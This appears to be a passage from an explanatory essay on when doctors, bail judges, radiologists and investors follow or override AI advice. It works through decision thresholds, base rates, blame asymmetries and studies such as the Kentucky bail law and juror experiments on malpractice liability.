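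Doctors also can't rely on quick feedback to correct their trust in AI. As in the biopsy example, they may never find out whether they or the AI was right if nobody follows up on the case. Follow-up can take months, and it may not give a clear answer for conditions with no definitive test.

A single break-even reliability also isn't enough when disease rates are low, for the same reason the share of late flights mattered in the earlier example. Suppose an AI is right for 90% of patients with a condition and 90% of those without it. If 15% of patients have the condition, a positive result is right 61% of the time. If only 4% have it, close to the average for all the conditions the AI predicted in the X-ray experiment, a positive result is right about 27% of the time and a negative one more than 99%. A doctor who recommends follow-up when the probability is above one in three should act on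 the positive result in the first case but not the second.

Doctor and patient can have different thresholds for following an AI's advice because much of the loss from a bad decision falls on the patient. In the earlier formula, effort lowers the reliability an AI needs by λ / (*G* + *L*). If checking the advice takes $10 worth of a doctor's time and the difference between a right and a wrong decision is worth $10,000 to the patient, the reduction is only 0.001, so for the patient's sake the doctor should follow the AI only if it is practically as accurate as the doctor. But a doctor who earns the same fee either way has no direct financial stake in being right, so *G* + *L* is zero and any effort is a reason to accept the advice.

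Professional standards, concern for patients and legal liability all limit the influence of money on doctors, but it is unclear how well they would hold up against larger sums. Camerer and Hogarth found that people tend to be less generous with real money than they say they would be. Medical students who gave up 2 yuan for a charity might behave differently if a second prescription paid a day's wages. Field experiments could help to answer this. Miao and Wang (2025), in *The Impact of AI on Professional Decision-Making*, registered one for 2026 in which actors playing patients bring an AI's suggestions to doctors.

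Doctors also have no equivalent of the "compute" button in the assembly-line game, because their own reading may be wrong too. Even a cautious recommendation for follow-up can lead to unnecessary tests and treatment.

A heavier penalty can increase reliance on an AI instead of reducing it, depending on which mistake it applies to. When a missed disease is twice as bad as a false alarm, follow-up is justified only if the chance of disease is above 33%, so a positive result that is right 27% of the time isn't enough. If a missed disease becomes four times as bad, the threshold falls to 20%, and the doctor should follow the same advice.

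## When blame depends on whether the advice was followed

In the experiments so far, the penalty for a mistake was the same whether the person had followed the AI or gone against it. For professionals, the blame often depends on what the AI advised. A doctor who misses a tumour that software had marked must explain why they ignored the warning, while a doctor who misses one that the software also missed can say that it was hard to see. This can give people good reason to follow advice they think is wrong.

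### An extra penalty for errors made against the AI

Suppose a professional has already formed a judgement and the AI disagrees with it. Let *p* be the chance that the AI is right in such cases and *q* the chance that the professional is. A right decision earns *G* and a wrong one costs *L*, as before, but a wrong decision made against the AI's advice costs an extra *B*. Following the advice is still worth *p*(*G* + *L*) − *L*. Overriding it is now worth *q*(*G* + *L*) − *L* − (1 − *q*)*B*, because the professional pays the extra penalty only if the override turns out to be a mistake. Following therefore pays when

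*p* ≥ *q* − (1 − *q*)*B* / (*G* + *L*).

The penalty lowers how reliable the AI must be for professionals to follow its advice. The effect is largest when they doubt their own judgement, because someone who is certain of being right doesn't expect to be penalised.

On a yes-or-no question, exactly one of the two is right when they disagree, so *p* is 1 − *q*. The professional should then override the AI only if

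*q* > (*G* + *L* + *B*) / (2(*G* + *L*) + *B*).

Without the penalty, this threshold is one half, so the professional chooses whichever answer is more likely to be right. As *B* grows, the threshold rises towards one.

Suppose a doctor at +4/−16 is right in 60% of disagreements with an AI, and the AI is right in the other 40%. The table shows the effect of an extra penalty of 15 for errors made against the advice, errors made by following it, or both.

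| Extra penalty against / with the AI | Value of following | Value of overriding | Confidence needed to override |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 / 0 | −8 | −4 | 50% |
| 15 / 0 | −8 | −10 | 64% |
| 15 / 15 | −17 | −10 | 50% |
| 0 / 15 | −17 | −4 | 36% |

With no extra penalty, the doctor overrides the AI. If only overrides carry the penalty, a self-interested doctor follows the AI, and the patient's chance of a right decision falls from 60% to 40%. Adding an equal penalty for errors made by following the AI cancels out the first, so the doctor overrides the AI again. If only errors made by following carry the penalty, a doctor who is just 40% sure will override an AI that is right 60% of the time.

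Reducing the blame for errors made with the AI works the same way as adding blame for errors made against it. If following the advice cut the penalty for a mistake by 10, the doctor would need to be 67% sure before overriding it.

### Bail recommendations in Kentucky

Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, studied a Kentucky law that may have given judges this kind of protection. Before the law, court officers scored arrested people from 0 to 24 for the risk that they would fail to appear in court or be arrested again. An officer then described the case to a judge by phone and could mention whether the risk was low (0–5), moderate (6–13) or high. The scoring stayed the same, but from 8 June 2011 the law recommended releasing low- and moderate-risk defendants without requiring them to post money. A judge could depart from the recommendation by giving a reason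 as short as "flight risk".

Albright set out two theories of why recommendations affect judges' decisions. If they matter only because they reveal risk, this recommendation should have changed nothing, because judges could already hear the risk level. If they reduce blame, judges should have required money less often for low- and moderate-risk defendants.

In Albright's model, judges take the blame when someone they released without money bail commits a crime or misses court, but nobody can tell whether a detained person would have done so. Suppose requiring money bail always leads to detention, and a judge gives ten times as much weight to a bad release as to a detention. The judge will then require money bail whenever the risk of a crime or missed court date is above 10%. If the recommendation halves the blame for a bad release, that threshold rises to 20%.

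The data covered about 131,000 cases. Before the law, judges released 31% of low- and moderate-risk defendants without requiring money. After the law, this share rose by 15 percentage points, or about half, relative to high-risk cases, which had no recommendation. Some of the increase might have come from another part of the law, which required judges to consider the risk level, which had been optional. To allow for this, Albright looked at the boundary between low and moderate risk, where the recommendation was the same on both sides, and estimated that judges had already been using the levels in about 80% of cases.

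After this adjustment, the recommendation raised the rate of lenient decisions by 4.6 to 6.2 percentage points for defendants just below the high-risk boundary, a relative increase of 30–40%. The range reflects uncertainty about how much hearing "moderate" instead of "high" alone affected judges. It treats the 80% estimate as exact and leaves out sampling error, even though the data cover less than three months before the law. A simpler check supports the result. Among people charged with minor offences who had no risk factors, and were therefore obviously low-risk, the rate of lenient decisions rose by about 15 points from 66%.

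The study makes it unlikely that judges were mainly responding to new information about who was risky. It doesn't show that they were responding to blame, because Albright inferred how much errors mattered to judges from their decisions. The risk levels ranked defendants without giving a probability, so some judges may have taken the recommendation to mean that "moderate" risk was lower than they had thought. Others may have accepted the legislature's view of how much risk was tolerable, or wanted to avoid giving a reason for overriding the recommendation. Albright's direct evidence about blame is anecdotal, such as reports that New York judges said they released people only because the law forced them to. The recommendations only ever favoured leniency, so the study can't show what happens when a judge overrides advice to detain someone.

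Pressure to follow a recommendation can sometimes improve decisions. If judges are blamed only for releasing people, they may detain too many, and a recommendation to release that protects them from blame can correct this. Judges may also overestimate their own judgement. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2022) found that 90% of the bail judges studied did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most of these judges' overrides were no better than random. Penalising overrides would improve such judges' decisions, even though it would worsen those of the doctor in the example above.

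### The recommendation as a reference point

*Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2022) presents a general model of people who suffer an extra loss when they make a mistake by going against a recommendation. The loss may come from institutions, through audits, lawsuits or bad publicity. It may also come from loss aversion, if people feel a loss when they do worse than the advice would have done, so an override penalty can exist even if nobody else learns of the mistake. For someone who gives such losses double weight, *B* equals *G* + *L*, so they will override the AI only when they are more than two-thirds sure it is wrong.

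One of their examples shows how much information this can waste. A person and an algorithm each see a different random number between 0 and 1. The risky choice turns out badly if the two numbers add up to 1 or more, and is the right one otherwise. The algorithm recommends "safe" if its number is above one half and "risky" if not. The table gives the error rates when both kinds of mistake are equally bad.

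| What the person receives | Error rate without override blame | Error rate if the person follows every recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| No advice | 25% | – |
| "Safe" or "risky" | 12.5% | 25% |
| "Safe", "risky" or, in the middle third, "don't know" | 8.3% | 13.9% |

Someone who combines the advice with their own number makes half as many mistakes as someone without advice. If fear of blame makes them follow every recommendation, they lose the whole benefit, because their own number no longer affects the decision. Milder blame does much less damage. Doubling the penalty for mistakes made by going against the advice raises the error rate only from 12.5% to 13.9%, because it changes only borderline decisions.

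Allowing the algorithm to answer "don't know" reduces errors by 4 points when there is no override blame and by 11 when the person follows every recommendation. This option gives the person more information about the algorithm's number and leaves them free to use their own judgement where the algorithm is least useful. McLaughlin and Spiess also show that when one recommendation is particularly hard to override, designers should generally have the algorithm give it less often. In some settings, people can make worse decisions with advice than without it.

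The people in this model understand exactly how informative the advice is, so any excess reliance must come from the penalty for disagreeing. In real data, someone who simply overestimated the algorithm could behave the same way.

### How jurors judge doctors who reject AI advice

Some legal scholars worried instead that doctors would be held liable for following unusual advice from an AI, because malpractice law tends to favour standard treatment. *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) tested this with a representative sample of American adults. Participants read about a doctor treating a woman with ovarian cancer. An AI recommended either a standard dose of chemotherapy or one five times as large, the doctor accepted or rejected the advice, and the treatment harmed the patient. Participants then rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable doctor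 could have made the same decision.

Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, repeated the experiment in the United States and Germany in 2023 and 2024. They included German doctors because German courts rely heavily on court-appointed medical experts. The table groups the average ratings by the treatment the patient received.

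| Dose given | Dose the AI recommended | US public, 2020 | US public, 2023 | German public | German doctors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Standard | 5.8 | 5.5 | 5.2 | 6.0 |
| Standard | Nonstandard | 4.6 | 5.0 | 4.9 | 5.8 |
| Nonstandard | Nonstandard | 5.1 | 5.2 | 4.8 | 6.1 |
| Nonstandard | Standard | 3.9 | 4.7 | 4.7 | 5.3 |

In every group, people judged the same treatment with the same harmful result more favourably when the AI had recommended it, although the difference was tiny among the German public for the nonstandard dose. People therefore generally blamed doctors more for rejecting the AI's advice than for following it.

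The effect was much smaller in the later American sample. For either dose, the AI's support raised the rating by 1.2 points in 2020 but only 0.4 in 2023. Tacconelli and colleagues call their results a replication, which is true of the pattern but not the size of the effect. Attitudes may have changed, but the studies also recruited people through different companies and excluded about a third of them in the first study and almost half in the second.

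When the AI instead recommends a nonstandard treatment, a doctor who accepts the advice gains credit for following the AI but loses credit for abandoning standard treatment. In the later study these effects roughly cancelled out, and Tacconelli and colleagues conclude that people judged accepting and rejecting such advice as equally reasonable. This is less certain for German doctors, whose ratings are compatible with anything from a slight preference for rejecting the advice to a 0.67-point preference for accepting it. The upper end of that range is almost as large as the 0.72-point difference for standard advice.

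Radiologists face a similar penalty. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment in which more than 1,300 people acted as jurors in imaginary lawsuits. In one case, a radiologist had missed bleeding in a patient's brain. Just over 56% of participants sided with the patient when the case didn't mention AI, compared with 50% when an AI had also missed the bleeding and nearly 75% when the AI had found it.

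These figures give a rough idea of how blame could affect treatment. The typical radiologist in Agarwal and colleagues' study treated a missed disease as twice as bad as a false alarm, which implies following up when the chance of disease is above about 33%. In the jurors' verdicts, a radiologist who missed a problem was about 1.5 times as likely to lose the lawsuit if the AI had flagged it. If the radiologist's concern about missing a disease rose in proportion, a miss would become three times as bad as a false alarm, and the threshold would fall to 25%. The radiologist would then follow up the positive result in the earlier example, which had a 27% chance of being right, even though the disease was no more dangerous to the patient than before. Unnecessary follow-up rarely leads to a lawsuit, so the risk of being blamed for a false alarm would do little to offset this.

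Michael Bernstein, who led the study, suggests that jurors blame radiologists because people tend to think "AI is magic and gets everything perfect". Information about the AI's errors did make jurors more lenient. When the AI had also missed the bleeding, telling jurors how often its "normal" results were wrong reduced the share who sided with the patient from a half to a third. But if the stated error rate was low, jurors may instead have been more lenient because the AI's mistake convinced them that the bleeding was very hard to see.

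Hindsight adds to the penalty for overriding the AI. When the question is whether a scan is normal, overriding it is a mistake only if the AI was right. Nobody sues when a radiologist correctly ignores a false alarm, so jurors never see those cases.

The order of work also matters. In *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, 282 people judged a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed that an AI had correctly flagged. When the radiologist had read the scan only once, with the AI's result available, 74.7% sided with the patient. When the radiologist had read it first without the AI and then again with it, 52.9% did. According to Penn State's *How AI integrated clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*, the researchers' earlier work used the same case. When there was no AI, 56% sided with the patient, which is close to the 52.9%, so reading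 the scan twice may remove most of the penalty, though it takes more of the radiologist's time.

The juror experiments measure a penalty that Albright could only infer, but they don't show whether doctors respond to it. Jurors may also punish disagreement because they believe the AI is reliable, so the experiments don't fully separate beliefs from blame. Jurors' trust in an AI can then give doctors a reason to follow it. The verdicts also come from individuals who read short descriptions, without hearing opposing experts or deliberating with other jurors.

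### Advice to invest and advice not to invest

People's beliefs about an AI's abilities can also make them respond differently to its two possible recommendations. In *Asymmetric Algorithm Aversion*, Basu, Dennis and colleagues studied this among investment experts using two randomised experiments, a field study and interviews. The experts' evaluations changed significantly when an AI advised them not to invest, but not when it advised them to invest.

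The researchers' explanation distinguishes explicit knowledge, which can be written down, from tacit knowledge, which is harder to put into words. A company's accounts are explicit, while a feel for whether a team will work well together is tacit. The experts thought AI could use explicit knowledge but doubted it could use tacit knowledge. They found a negative recommendation credible because a serious problem in the explicit information is enough to reject an investment. A good investment has to be sound on both counts, so a positive recommendation only prompted them to examine the tacit side themselves.

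Responding more strongly to negative advice can be reasonable. Suppose an expert thinks a company has a 90% chance of passing the explicit test and, if it does, a 50% chance of passing the tacit one. The chance that it is a good investment is then 45%. If the AI checks only the explicit test and never makes a mistake, a negative recommendation lowers that chance to zero, while a positive one raises it only to 50%. An expert with no bias against AI should therefore respond nine times as strongly to the negative advice.

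Loss aversion could produce a similar pattern, since someone who fears losing money more than missing a gain might pay more attention to warnings. Basu and colleagues reject this explanation because fear of losses should also make a human's warnings more persuasive, but the experts didn't show the same asymmetry when the advice came from a person.

Blame could also make warnings more influential, because an expert who invests despite a warning and loses money has a visible loss to explain, while one who turns down a company that later succeeds may never have to explain that decision. McLaughlin and Spiess expect penalties to be lopsided in this way. The comparison with human advice counts against this explanation too, unless ignoring an AI's warning is harder to defend than ignoring a colleague's. The interviews support the explanation based on beliefs, but people may be more willing to tell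 an interviewer that they doubt an AI's abilities than that they fear blame.

Researchers could separate the two explanations by giving experts the same advice and randomly varying whether anyone else will find out what it was. Secret advice would be just as informative, but nobody could blame an expert for ignoring it.
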